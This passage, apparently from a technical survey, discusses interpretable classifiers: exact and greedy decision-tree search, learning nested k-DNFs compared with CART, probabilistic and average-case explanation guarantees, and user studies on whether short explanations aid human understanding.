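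Optimal trees did best when they minimised errors directly, but CART did worse with errors than with Gini impurity. The rule g shows why CART can struggle with errors. Whichever feature is tested first, both groups still contain more refusals than approvals, so a tree that stops there makes eight errors, as many as with no test. Counting errors therefore gives a greedy method no basis for choosing a first test, whereas Gini impurity at least shows that a₁ is informative.

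### How deep can exact search go?

Exact search for decision trees of depth three is now routine. For Van der Linden and colleagues, it took minutes at most on a million examples with 300 yes/no features. At depth four, the search took more than two hours on only 100,000 examples with 300 features.

Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, get further by searching fewer features at a time. They let a random forest pick 20 promising features, find the best tree that uses only those, keep the features in that tree and replace the others with new candidates. With only 20 features, many examples become identical, and the solver can treat them as one example with a weight. They tested this on five datasets with 230 to 758 yes/no features and up to 786,363 examples, with a limit of ten minutes per run:

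| Depth | Median time, exact search over all features | Median time, 20 features at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 98 s | 13 s |
| 4 | 607 s (time limit) | 18 s |
| 5 | no tree found | 42 s |
| 6 | no tree found | 95 s |
| 7 | no tree found | 224 s |

The faster method does not guarantee the best tree over all features, but it seems to lose little accuracy. In 60 of the 75 runs that Tu and Fan could compare at depths two to four, its training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact search's.

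*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents the SPLIT algorithms, which search carefully near the root and greedily near the leaves. The paper reports that they are orders of magnitude faster than fully optimal methods, with a negligible loss in performance. This is consistent with the example of g, where greedy search fails only at the root. Once the tree has separated companies from private borrowers, each group has a rule with two conditions, which CART finds easily.

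Numeric features make exact search harder because each has many possible thresholds. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) report in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* that the best exact method for such data is practical only to a depth of about three or four. If stopped early, it may have optimized the left side of the tree but barely started on the right, and the result can be worse than a greedy tree. Their own method starts from the greedy tree, then tries trees that differ from it in one choice, then two, and so on. It still finds the optimal tree given enough time, and at depths four and five it produced better trees when stopped early.

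### Learning a nested k-DNF

Each term in a nested k-DNF is a prefix of a row in a k-by-k table of literals, so a learning program has to choose both the table and the terms. Cooper and colleagues do this with a simple three-step heuristic.

The program fills the table row by row, from left to right. For each place, it picks the literal that, together with the entries to its left, best fits class 1 and least fits class 0. A row can't contain the same feature twice. To keep the rows different, the program also avoids literals that appear near the start of earlier rows, as long as enough others remain.

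The algorithm then goes through the terms that the table allows, longest first. It takes a term if the term is true for more class 1 examples than class 0 examples among those not yet covered. It also takes any term that is true for some class 1 examples and no class 0 examples.

**Pruning.** Finally, the algorithm checks each chosen term on the examples that no other chosen term covers. It drops the term unless the term still covers more class 1 examples than class 0 examples among these.

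On the loan data with all 16 applicants and k = 2, the program can start with *income*, since the four literals in the rule are equally good. Income and no debt cover four approved applicants and no refused ones, while income and a guarantor cover three approved and one refused, so ¬*debt* comes next. The second row becomes *guarantor*, *home*. The table also allows the term *income* ∧ *guarantor*, and the program adds this term if it tries it first. Pruning then removes it, because the other two terms already cover its three approved applicants, and the lender's rule remains. Cooper and colleagues confirm that their program finds this formula from the full table of inputs, and that CART needs depth four to do the same.

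### The 2025 experiment

Cooper and colleagues compared this heuristic with CART on 11 public datasets, for k from 2 to 6, using k as the maximum depth of the CART trees. The datasets have between 122 and 6,167 examples. They converted the original features into yes/no features, giving between 11 and 68 per dataset. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, with five splits and ten runs of each method. The three Monks datasets come with their own test set, which contains every possible combination of feature values.

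Because nested k-DNFs do not treat the two classes alike, they also learned a formula for class 0 and used its complement as the classifier. Each cell below gives the test accuracy in percent of CART, the formula for class 1 and the formula for class 0, in that order:

| Dataset | Yes/no features | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance scale | 16 | 93.3 / 89.0 / 93.3 | 93.3 / 92.1 / 93.3 | 92.2 / 90.6 / 93.1 |
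| banknote | 28 | 86.4 / 89.0 / 83.4 | 95.5 / 90.5 / 86.2 | 99.0 / 90.0 / 88.5 |
| car evaluation | 14 | 85.8 / 77.8 / 73.4 | 91.7 / 83.2 / 92.1 | 93.6 / 83.0 / 91.8 |
| compas | 25 | 64.5 / 64.0 / 65.7 | 66.4 / 66.1 / 67.1 | 67.0 / 66.5 / 67.7 |
| diabetes | 43 | 77.0 / 78.7 / 76.2 | 77.4 / 79.6 / 77.5 | 77.4 / 79.6 / 77.0 |
| iris | 12 | 98.0 / 96.0 / 99.3 | 98.0 / 98.6 / 98.0 | 98.0 / 97.3 / 98.0 |
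| lymph | 68 | 81.3 / 76.7 / 85.3 | 85.1 / 82.1 / 86.1 | 84.3 / 80.4 / 86.3 |
| Monks-1 | 11 | 75.0 / 75.0 / 66.7 | 83.3 / 78.5 / 75.2 | 83.3 / 91.2 / 80.5 |
| Monks-2 | 11 | 56.9 / 60.7 / 60.3 | 61.3 / 65.2 / 63.5 | 78.9 / 67.6 / 73.6 |
| Monks-3 | 11 | 97.2 / 97.2 / 97.2 | 95.4 / 97.2 / 94.6 | 92.6 / 87.1 / 88.2 |
| tic-tac-toe | 27 | 68.2 / 68.8 / 68.3 | 81.8 / 75.3 / 80.2 | 92.3 / 77.6 / 79.4 |

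Cooper and colleagues call the results comparable overall, which is fair for small k but overstates the formula's accuracy relative to CART for large k. On the diabetes data, the formula for class 1 is more accurate than CART at every k, with 79.56% against 77.42% at k = 4. On the banknote data, it is more accurate at k = 2 but much less accurate at k = 6, where it reaches 90.01% and CART reaches 99.02%. Over all 55 combinations of dataset and k, it is more accurate than CART in 13, equal in three and less accurate in 39.

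The averages over the 11 datasets show how the gap opens:

| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART, accuracy | 80.3% | 82.3% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| formula for class 1, accuracy | 79.4% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| formula for class 0, accuracy | 79.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
| better formula for each dataset, accuracy | 81.0% | 83.4% | 84.4% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
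| leaves in the CART tree | 3.7 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 18.0 | 26.8 |
| terms in the formula for class 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

On some datasets, accuracy depends heavily on which class the formula describes. For car evaluation at k = 4, the difference is nine points. Always choosing the better of the two formulas would give slightly higher accuracy than CART at k = 2 and 3, about the same at k = 4, and lower accuracy at k = 5 and 6. This comparison slightly favors the formulas because it chooses between them by test accuracy, but a lender could make much the same choice using data held back from training.

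Comparing the number of leaves with the number of terms exaggerates how much smaller the formulas are than the trees, because leaves cover both classes and terms describe only class 1. For the compas data at k = 6, the average tree has 51.4 leaves and the average formula has 6.4 terms. If about half the leaves belong to each class, counting only those for class 1 reduces the formulas' average advantage at k = 6 from nearly four to one to about two to one, and for tic-tac-toe (33.8 leaves, 15.0 terms) it almost disappears. The formula also omits the reasons for the other class, and there may be many more of those. The sizes come from the best of the ten runs, while the accuracies are averages over all ten.

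The formulas may stop improving because, on these data, the heuristic makes little use of the overlapping terms that set nested k-DNFs apart. At k = 4, the formulas average at most four terms on seven of the 11 datasets, and any k-DNF with at most k terms qualifies as nested without a table. On the banknote data, they average only 2.6 terms even at k = 6. For car evaluation, the accuracy of the formula for class 1 falls from 84.5% at k = 3 to 83.0% at k = 6, although every nested 3-DNF is also a nested 6-DNF. Some of this drop may be overfitting, but I would attribute most of it to the search. Cooper and colleagues noticed that accuracy varied between runs, and they expect better heuristics to do significantly better.

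### Searching with a solver

Bousdira and colleagues replace the heuristic with a SAT solver. They translate the conditions on the table and the terms into a logical formula, so the solver can search for a table and terms that work together instead of fixing the table first. A mistake in the translation could allow a classifier that exceeds the limit or rule out one that meets it, so they verified the translation formally.

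In their experiments, nested DNFs were as accurate as random forests. This is much stronger than the 2025 result, because forests are usually more accurate than single trees, and it supports the view that the heuristic was the weak part. Nested DNFs can't match forests on every dataset, though, because a forest can use hundreds of features and a nested k-DNF can use at most k².

Jaakkola and colleagues found something similar for their short formulas, which use a few selected features. Across 12 experiments, these formulas were about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, despite the ten-point loss on road safety data. So in many tables of ordinary size, a few features seem to contain most of the usable information.

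### What the limit costs

The CART averages give a rough estimate of the accuracy lost at each k. Compared with trees of depth six, the loss is 6.8 percentage points at k = 2, 4.8 at k = 3, 2.7 at k = 4 and 1.3 at k = 5. A few datasets account for most of this loss. Between k = 2 and k = 6, accuracy rises by 24 points on Tic-tac-toe and 22 on Monks-2, but by only 2.5 on compas and less than half a point on Diabetes. The limit lowers accuracy substantially when the data follow an exact rule that needs many features, but only slightly when the data are so noisy that extra features hardly help.

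Raising k above 5 or 6 seems to improve the accuracy of single trees very little. In experiments by van der Linden and colleagues, CART without a depth limit had almost the same accuracy as an optimal tree of depth five. Tu and Fan trained trees up to depth seven, and test accuracy was highest at depth three for two datasets, depth four for two and depth five for one. Very large datasets can be an exception, since CART without a depth limit kept improving on them as it got more examples.

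The comparison between trees and nested k-DNFs is tentative. It tests one heuristic against another, and CART has been in use for four decades, while the program for nested k-DNFs is a first attempt. Several datasets are also tiny. The test sets for iris and lymph have about 30 examples, so misclassifying one example lowers accuracy on that split by more than three percentage points.

Counting yes/no features also distorts what k means. The banknote data have only four original measurements, which became 28 yes/no features. If an explanation counted each measurement once, every classifier for these data, including the random forest, would meet the limit at k = 4. At k = 6, every classifier would meet it on seven of the 11 datasets (balance scale, banknote, car evaluation, iris and the three Monks problems), because each has at most six original features. Only the other four can be used to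 test whether a model stays accurate while ignoring most of what the data contain.

Cooper and colleagues propose comparing optimal nested k-DNFs with optimal trees of depth k. Exact solvers can already find optimal trees for k = 3, and often for k = 4, on datasets of this size. The SAT encoding makes exact search possible for nested k-DNFs too.

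## Would a weaker requirement admit more models?

Cooper and colleagues require every input, including inputs that never occur, to have a short explanation that holds for every combination of the remaining features. A weaker requirement could let an explanation fail occasionally, let a few inputs have long explanations, or exclude inputs that never occur.

### Explanations that hold with high probability

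In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) argue that a full guarantee is too rigid for models with very many features. In image classification, changing a small patch of the image often changes the predicted class. A set of pixels that guarantees the class must therefore cover much of the image, even if the object is small.

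They propose letting the decision change with a small probability. For an input v and a threshold δ, such as 0.95, a set S of features counts as an explanation if

Pr[κ(z) = κ(v)] ≥ δ,

where z agrees with v on S, and each other feature of z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the rest. With δ = 1, S is a weak AXp.

Explanations can be much shorter if they only have to make the model's decision very likely. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes/no features. A yes on the first is worth 1,000 points, a yes on any other is worth one point, and the model approves applicants with at least 1,250 points. For an applicant with a yes on every feature, an explanation that guarantees approval needs 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But the first feature alone gives a probability of approval above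 0.999999 if the others are set at random, because about half of the other 999 will be yes and approval requires only 250.

Majority vote also gains a lot, but not enough. With 101 features, a full guarantee takes 51. Suppose we fix only 20 features that agree with a "yes" outcome. The outcome stays the same if at least 31 of the other 81 are also 1. On average 40.5 of them are, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the probability is about 0.987. In general, if we fix s agreeing features out of n, the expected result is s/√(n − s) standard deviations away from a tie. To keep the probability constant as n grows, s has to grow in proportion to √n:

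| Features in the vote | Full guarantee | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 51 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,001 | 501 | 71 | 51 |
| 10,001 | 5,001 | 230 | 164 |

Choosing different features would not lower these numbers. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, for a linear model and uniformly random inputs, the best explanation of a given size consists of the features that contribute most to the decision. In a majority vote, all features that agree with the decision contribute equally, so the family of majority votes still fails for every δ above 1/2.

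Some models gain nothing from the weaker requirement. If even one feature of a parity function is left free, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so explanations still need all n features. Explanations of refusals by the lender who approves anyone meeting at least one of n grounds also need all n, because an applicant would meet any omitted ground half the time and then be approved.

The 1,000-feature model also makes some decisions that need large explanations. An applicant with only the first feature scores 1,000 points and is refused. Explaining this refusal with δ = 0.95 takes 528 features, because the model would almost certainly approve a random applicant with the first feature.

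### A family that qualifies only with the weaker guarantee

The weaker requirement admits some new families. Suppose a lender has lists of five conditions and five warning signs. It refuses anyone who fails a condition. It approves anyone who meets all five, unless the applicant also shows all five warning signs. In that case, a committee of m members decides by majority vote. The features are the conditions, the warning signs and the votes.

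With δ = 0.95, every decision has an explanation of at most five features:

- A failed condition guarantees refusal by itself.
- Meeting all five conditions leads to approval with probability 63/64. Only one in 32 random applicants shows all five warning signs, and the committee approves half of those.
- Showing all five warning signs leads to refusal with probability 63/64, because only one in 32 applicants meets all five conditions, and the committee refuses half of those.

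A full guarantee for a committee decision would need five features and more than half of the m votes. The family of these lenders, one for each odd m, therefore meets the relaxed requirement with k = 5 but not the original one.

However, the committee could approve one applicant and refuse another when both meet all five conditions and show all five warning signs. The lender would tell the first that she met the conditions and the second that he showed the warning signs, although both explanations are true of both applicants. This can't happen with full guarantees, because every reason for approval there contradicts every reason for refusal. The proof that a tree of depth k² always exists relies on that contradiction, so it doesn't apply to the weaker requirement.

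### Where the probability comes from

The calculations above assume that all combinations of features are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. Suppose each of the 101 features is 1 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. The probability of a "yes" given the 20 agreeing features then falls from 98.7% to about 66%, although the classifier is the same.

One can use a more realistic distribution. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) states the definition for any distribution over inputs, and *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) also uses the distribution to choose between explanations, preferring the most likely ones as the most realistic. But someone then has to estimate the distribution, and an explanation can become wrong if the population of applicants changes. Subercaseaux and colleagues note that their argument for choosing features fails even when the features are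 independent, if they have different probabilities of being 1.

Even with the right distribution, an explanation with δ = 0.95 may be false for one in 20 of the people it describes. Someone refused a loan might find another applicant who matches the stated reasons and got one. Subercaseaux and colleagues warn that a company whose explanations fall short of the promised probability could face legal trouble. They also prove that for any δ below 1, increasing it even slightly can make the smallest explanation nearly √d times larger for some linear models with d features.

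### Weaker guarantees can be harder to compute

A weaker guarantee is often harder to find. For classifiers given as circuits, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether an explanation of at most k features exists is complete for NPᴾᴾ, a class that combines a search over sets with a counting problem for each set. Sampling random inputs makes the counting manageable if we accept a small error in the probability, but the search remains hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the size of the smallest explanation within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α above 0.

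The counting is easy in a decision tree, since one can add up the counts for each leaf. But Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) show in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds a smallest probabilistic explanation, or even one from which no more features can be removed. When an explanation must fully guarantee the output, deleting features one at a time easily produces one that cannot be reduced further.

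Deletion fails because fixing more features can lower the probability. In an example from Arenas and colleagues, a tree with three features returns 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. For the input where all three are 1, fixing all three features guarantees the output. Freeing any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, which is below the threshold δ = 5/8, so the deletion algorithm stops with all three. But the empty set is also an explanation, since the tree returns 1 for five of the eight inputs.

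Arenas and Barcelo, in the journal version of *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, add that even approximating the smallest explanation is hard, under a widely believed complexity assumption. Some cases are easier. Deletion works for monotone trees, where one can drop the features that count against the decision, and adding any other feature never lowers the probability. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, give algorithms that efficiently find smallest explanations for rule lists with few terms and for trees with few leaves of one class.

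For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and use binary search to find how many are needed, estimating each probability by sampling. They first choose the threshold at random from a small interval around δ to avoid borderline cases that sampling can't settle. The running time is polynomial, but they say 500 features already require a lot of computation with an interval of ±0.1 and a 1% risk of failure.

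Ordinary decision trees may have little need for probabilistic explanations. In *Enhancing the Intelligibility of Boolean Decision Trees*, Bounia trained CART trees with default settings and computed the smallest explanations that fully guaranteed their decisions. On 15 of the 18 datasets listed, these explanations averaged fewer than seven features, although the trees were up to 20 tests deep. The largest average was 10.8, for data on fetal health. Bounia also tested a greedy method that repeatedly adds the feature that raises the probability most. When it chose from the features on the input's path, its average probability was within 0.006 of the best possible on 16 of the datasets. An exact search with a solver took between 19 and 25 minutes per decision on the three hardest datasets.

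### A limit on the average

Instead of weakening the guarantee, one can keep it and allow long explanations for a few inputs. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, measure a classifier by the average size of its smallest explanations over all inputs:

average size = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ C(f, v), summed over all inputs v.

This admits the long rule list that refuses an applicant if any of n features is 1, since only its one approved input needs all n features and every other input needs just one. The average is

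1 + (n − 1)/2ⁿ,

which is never more than 1.25. Lists with wider rules can qualify too. Suppose each rule has w conditions and no two rules share a feature. A random input then meets the conditions of any given rule with probability 1/2ʷ, so on average the list goes through at most 2ʷ rules before one applies. Explaining a decision takes at most w features for that rule and one for each earlier rule, so the average is at most w + 2ʷ − 1. For two conditions per rule, that is five features, however long the list is.

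Explanations can be short on average but long for the decisions people care about most, because the one input that needs a long explanation may be common in practice. If half of real applicants have that input, their average explanation size is (n + 1)/2, or 10.5 for n = 20.

Majority and parity don't benefit, because all their inputs are equally expensive. The lender with a committee doesn't qualify either. Only one in 1,024 random applications reaches the committee, but the explanations of those decisions grow with m, and the average grows with them:

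| Family | Full guarantee, worst input | δ = 0.95, worst input | Full guarantee, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| long rule list, n features | n | n | at most 1.25 |
| lender with a committee of m | 5 + (m + 1)/2 | at most 5 | grows like m/2,048 |
| majority of n features | (n + 1)/2 | grows like 1.6√n | (n + 1)/2 |
| parity of n features | n | n | n |

Blanc and colleagues also define a version that relaxes both requirements by averaging explanation sizes and allowing explanations to fail with probability ε. This version admits the rule list and the lender with a committee, but still excludes majority and parity.

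Classifiers with a small average explanation size are similar to shallow trees. If the average is k, Blanc and colleagues show that some tree of depth at most a constant times k²/ε⁹ agrees with the classifier on all but a fraction ε of inputs. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε³/30 of inputs can need more than 30k/ε³ features. The remaining inputs all have explanations of at most that size, and a theorem by Clifford Smyth turns these explanations into a tree that agrees with the classifier on nearly all inputs. The depth bound doesn't depend on n, but for ε = 0.1 the factor 1/ε⁹ is a billion, so the result is of theoretical interest only. Agreement on nearly all inputs can also mean very little, since a tree that refuses everyone agrees with the long rule list on every input except the one the list approves.

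Limiting only the average size does make explanations easier to find. Blanc and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that only needs to query the classifier. For most random inputs, it returns an explanation that fails with probability at most ε. The explanation's size is bounded by a polynomial in the average size, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. The hardness results don't apply because the algorithm doesn't have to succeed on every input or find the smallest explanation.

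The algorithm follows one path of an imaginary tree without building the rest. At each step, it adds the feature that does most to make the decision stable when some features change at random. An earlier heuristic, Anchors, adds the feature that most raises the probability of getting the same output. Suppose the output is the parity of two features among d. Neither feature raises that probability by itself, so Anchors may add all d − 2 irrelevant features before either relevant one. Blanc and colleagues' guarantees assume yes/no features and uniformly random inputs, and they call this the main limitation of their work.

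### Leaving out impossible inputs

An explanation may need some features only to rule out applicants who never occur, as in the variant of Tomas's case where no applicant with a guarantor is in debt. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) studies definitions in which the guarantee covers only inputs that satisfy known constraints. Every ordinary AXp contains an explanation of this kind, so constraints never make the shortest explanation longer.

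Constraints between features can make explanations much shorter. Suppose a lender's 101 features record whether an applicant's income is above 1,000, above 2,000 and so on up to 101,000, and the lender approves anyone with at least 51 yes answers. This is the majority function, and if the features were unconstrained, explaining any decision would take 51 of them. But an income above one threshold is also above all lower ones, so only 102 of the 2¹⁰¹ combinations are possible, and the answer for 51,000 alone explains every decision. The same holds for any odd number of thresholds, so this family qualifies with k = 1. Majority votes on unrelated features still fail, so whether a family qualifies depends on the data as well as the model.

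This relaxation needs no probabilities, but the constraints have to be correct. It can also produce explanations unrelated to how the classifier works. Suppose a lender approves everyone without an unpaid loan and looks at nothing else. The data also record whether an applicant has ever had a loan, and anyone with an unpaid loan must have had one. Under this constraint, "never had a loan" guarantees approval for someone who has never borrowed, even though the lender ignores that feature.

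Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and remove them by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs an explanation applies to. "No unpaid loan" covers everyone "never had a loan" covers, plus people who have repaid their loans, so only "no unpaid loan" remains.

But preferring coverage can make explanations longer. Suppose a lender approves anyone who passes ten tests or holds a certificate, and only people who have passed all ten tests can get the certificate. For a certificate holder, the certificate is a sufficient one-feature explanation. But the ten tests cover more people, so a preference for coverage selects the longer explanation. Checking that no explanation has greater coverage is also harder than checking an ordinary AXp. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this check is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level above coNP.

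Explanations are faster to compute if they have to hold only for the inputs in a sample, such as the training data. An algorithm can then find them in polynomial time, even if it can only query the model. But the explanations of different decisions may contradict each other. If the sample contains a mouse and an eagle, "feeds its young milk" may explain why the mouse is classified as a mammal, and "lays eggs" why the eagle isn't. A platypus does both, so the two explanations imply opposite classifications for it.

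The other example has the same form as the loan rule. In a sample of six cases, everyone with an income happens to have no debt, so income alone counts as an explanation for an approval. Tomas, who has an income and an unpaid debt, would be a counterexample, but he is not in the sample.

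## Do short explanations make decisions easier for people to understand?

The weaker requirements change which models qualify, but they are still based on the assumption that a person can follow an explanation if it has few enough features. Only experiments with people can test this assumption, and Cooper and colleagues report none. They also cite no study of readers to support their values of k, which range from 2 to 6.

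### Where values of k come from

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains image classifiers' decisions with sets of concepts, and judges the length of these explanations by the results of a user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. That study recommended a strict upper limit of 32 concepts. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and participants were most accurate with at most 8. Most of the explanations in the 2026 paper have 8 concepts or fewer, and so meet all three standards. Which of these numbers to use as the limit k depends on whether we care about what readers will tolerate, what they prefer or how accurate they are.

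*Fairer Software Made Easier (using "Keys")* (2021) argues for small rules on the grounds that short-term memory may hold as few as four to seven items. The number seven comes from George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which reviewed two main kinds of experiment. In one, people had to identify a stimulus, such as a tone, from a fixed set, and they began to make mistakes when the set had more than about seven. In the other, people repeated a list of digits, letters or words they had just heard, and they managed about seven. Miller suspected that the two numbers matched by coincidence.

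Neither task is much like reading an explanation. Someone holding a refusal letter doesn't have to remember the reasons in it, because she can reread them. Miller's memory limit also applies to the number of familiar units, or chunks, whatever their size. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, "good credit history" may be one item to a loan officer even if it summarises ten columns of data. Miller's article is a reason to expect some limit, but it doesn't support k = 7 or any other particular number of features.

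### Longer rules take longer to apply

Lage and colleagues tested how the form of a set of rules affects the people who use it. The rules recommended meals or medicines for invented aliens with food preferences or illnesses, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or say whether a change in one observation would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analyzed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question.

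| Change | Medicines, seconds | Recipes, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| one more line of rules (2 to 10 lines) | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| one more term in each line's output (2 to 5 terms) | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| one more new concept (1 to 5 concepts) | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| concepts written out in the rules instead of named and defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| one more repetition of the input conditions (2 to 5 times) | +1.9 | +0.9 |

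The two effects of concepts are statistically significant in both settings, but the effect of repetition is not significant in either. After correction for multiple tests, the paper's table shows significant effects of the number of lines and terms only for medicines, but its text reports them only for recipes. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. That may be partly because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions.

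A second per line is a small delay, but Lage and colleagues varied the size of the model around a decision while keeping the number of features that mattered to the decision the same. Every question required exactly three observations, however many lines the rules had, so the experiment doesn't quite test the effect of k.

A survey on decision trees comes closer to varying k. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) showed people decision trees for classifying animals, each with 3 to 11 leaves. Of the 69 respondents, mostly students and data-mining researchers, 52 answered all 98 questions. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question mattered most. For a single animal, this is the number of tests on its path. When respondents had to classify an animal, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons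 and made the question seem harder in 16 of 18. They still answered correctly 97.6% of the time, and depth did not affect their accuracy.

With trees of this size, longer paths slow people down, but there is little sign that they cause mistakes. An earlier experiment, reported in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), gave business students with no experience of such models three tasks: classifying a case, checking a statement against the model, and deciding whether two models were equivalent. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), larger models did make answers less accurate in that experiment, as well as slower and less confident, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that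 a model stops being useful to people above some level of complexity.

### Do people make better use of a model with fewer features?

People usually want to follow an explanation so that they can do something with it. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), for instance, say in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that interpretable models enable people to validate, adjust or override decisions. The largest experiments on this question give little support to that claim.

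In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight. Half of the participants could see its weights, and the others saw only its predictions. All of them saw the same apartments and predicted prices. Because every feature a linear model uses affects its predicted price, an explanation that guarantees that price has to include all of them. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing k = 2 with k = 8.

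People were much better at guessing the model's predictions when it had two features and they could see the weights. Judging from the test statistics, the difference from the other groups was about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, and 1.0 in the second, which had 750. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights.

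But being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. Following the model would have helped, since on average it was more accurate than the participants.

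The experiments also tested whether people notice a bad prediction. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicts

3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000.

Hardly anyone would pay that much for two extra bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, even though seeing the weight on bathrooms might have helped them spot the problem. The number of features made little difference.

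Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared. It was also absent in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. An explanation with two features can therefore be complete, correct and easy to follow, and still fail to help someone catch a mistake. However, all four experiments used the same kind of model and the same task, and none gave people a list of sufficient reasons for a yes/no decision.

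### Longer explanations can be more convincing

People may also not like short explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed 258 people pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. The two rules in each pair applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long one used four features: a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

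The table below shows the correlation between rule length and plausibility, measured by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means people preferred the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | τ | τ when people had to show they understood "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
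| films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not significantly prefer the shorter rule on any subject, and on two, cities and mushrooms, they preferred the longer one. Some of this preference may come from misunderstanding "and", because "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, whereas a rule with "and" applies only to cases that meet both conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment on these two subjects with people who had passed a test of whether they understood this. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, though the mushroom result is based on only ten pairs of rules.

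They also describe older studies with similar results. In 1993, Igor Kononenko found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The experts preferred naive Bayes, which showed them a weight for every feature. This preference fits poorly with Cooper and colleagues' definition, which includes shallow trees but excludes naive Bayes. In a study by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject, and smaller ones easier when they didn't.

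In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of events in maritime patrol and weather prediction on 123 online participants and five industry experts. Satisfaction depended on whether the causes in an explanation fitted together. The researchers concluded that which causes are relevant to people matters more than whether they prefer simple or complex explanations.

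I don't think these results are strong evidence against a limit on explanation size. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which rule people found believable. They distinguish this from comprehensibility, which they measure by how few mistakes people make when applying a rule. A preference for more reasons can even be dangerous. In the meningitis tree, the path with its superfluous symptoms would probably convince a doctor more than the AXp, which had only age and zone. The results do show that people won't necessarily accept a model with short explanations.

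### Features that mean nothing to the reader

The meningitis example also shows that a short explanation may be useless unless the reader knows what its features mean. A doctor who has never heard of "zone" can't judge a diagnosis based on it. Every feature counts as one toward the size limit, whether it is a person's age, a column that records the parity of all the others, or one digit of a code for the applicant's trade.

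In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much more comprehensible. A tree with meaningful names scored 1.54 on average against the same tree with meaningless names, not far below the 1.92 that a tree with four leaves scored against one with ten.

Short rules with clear features can also seem irrelevant. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote rules about cities, which a program had learned from public data. People rated "host city of the Olympic Summer Games" highly as a reason for a high quality of life. They gave low ratings to a rule that predicts a low quality of life for cities where nobody has made a record and the average January temperature is at most 16 degrees. The first rule has one condition and the second has two, so both would meet any sensible size limit.

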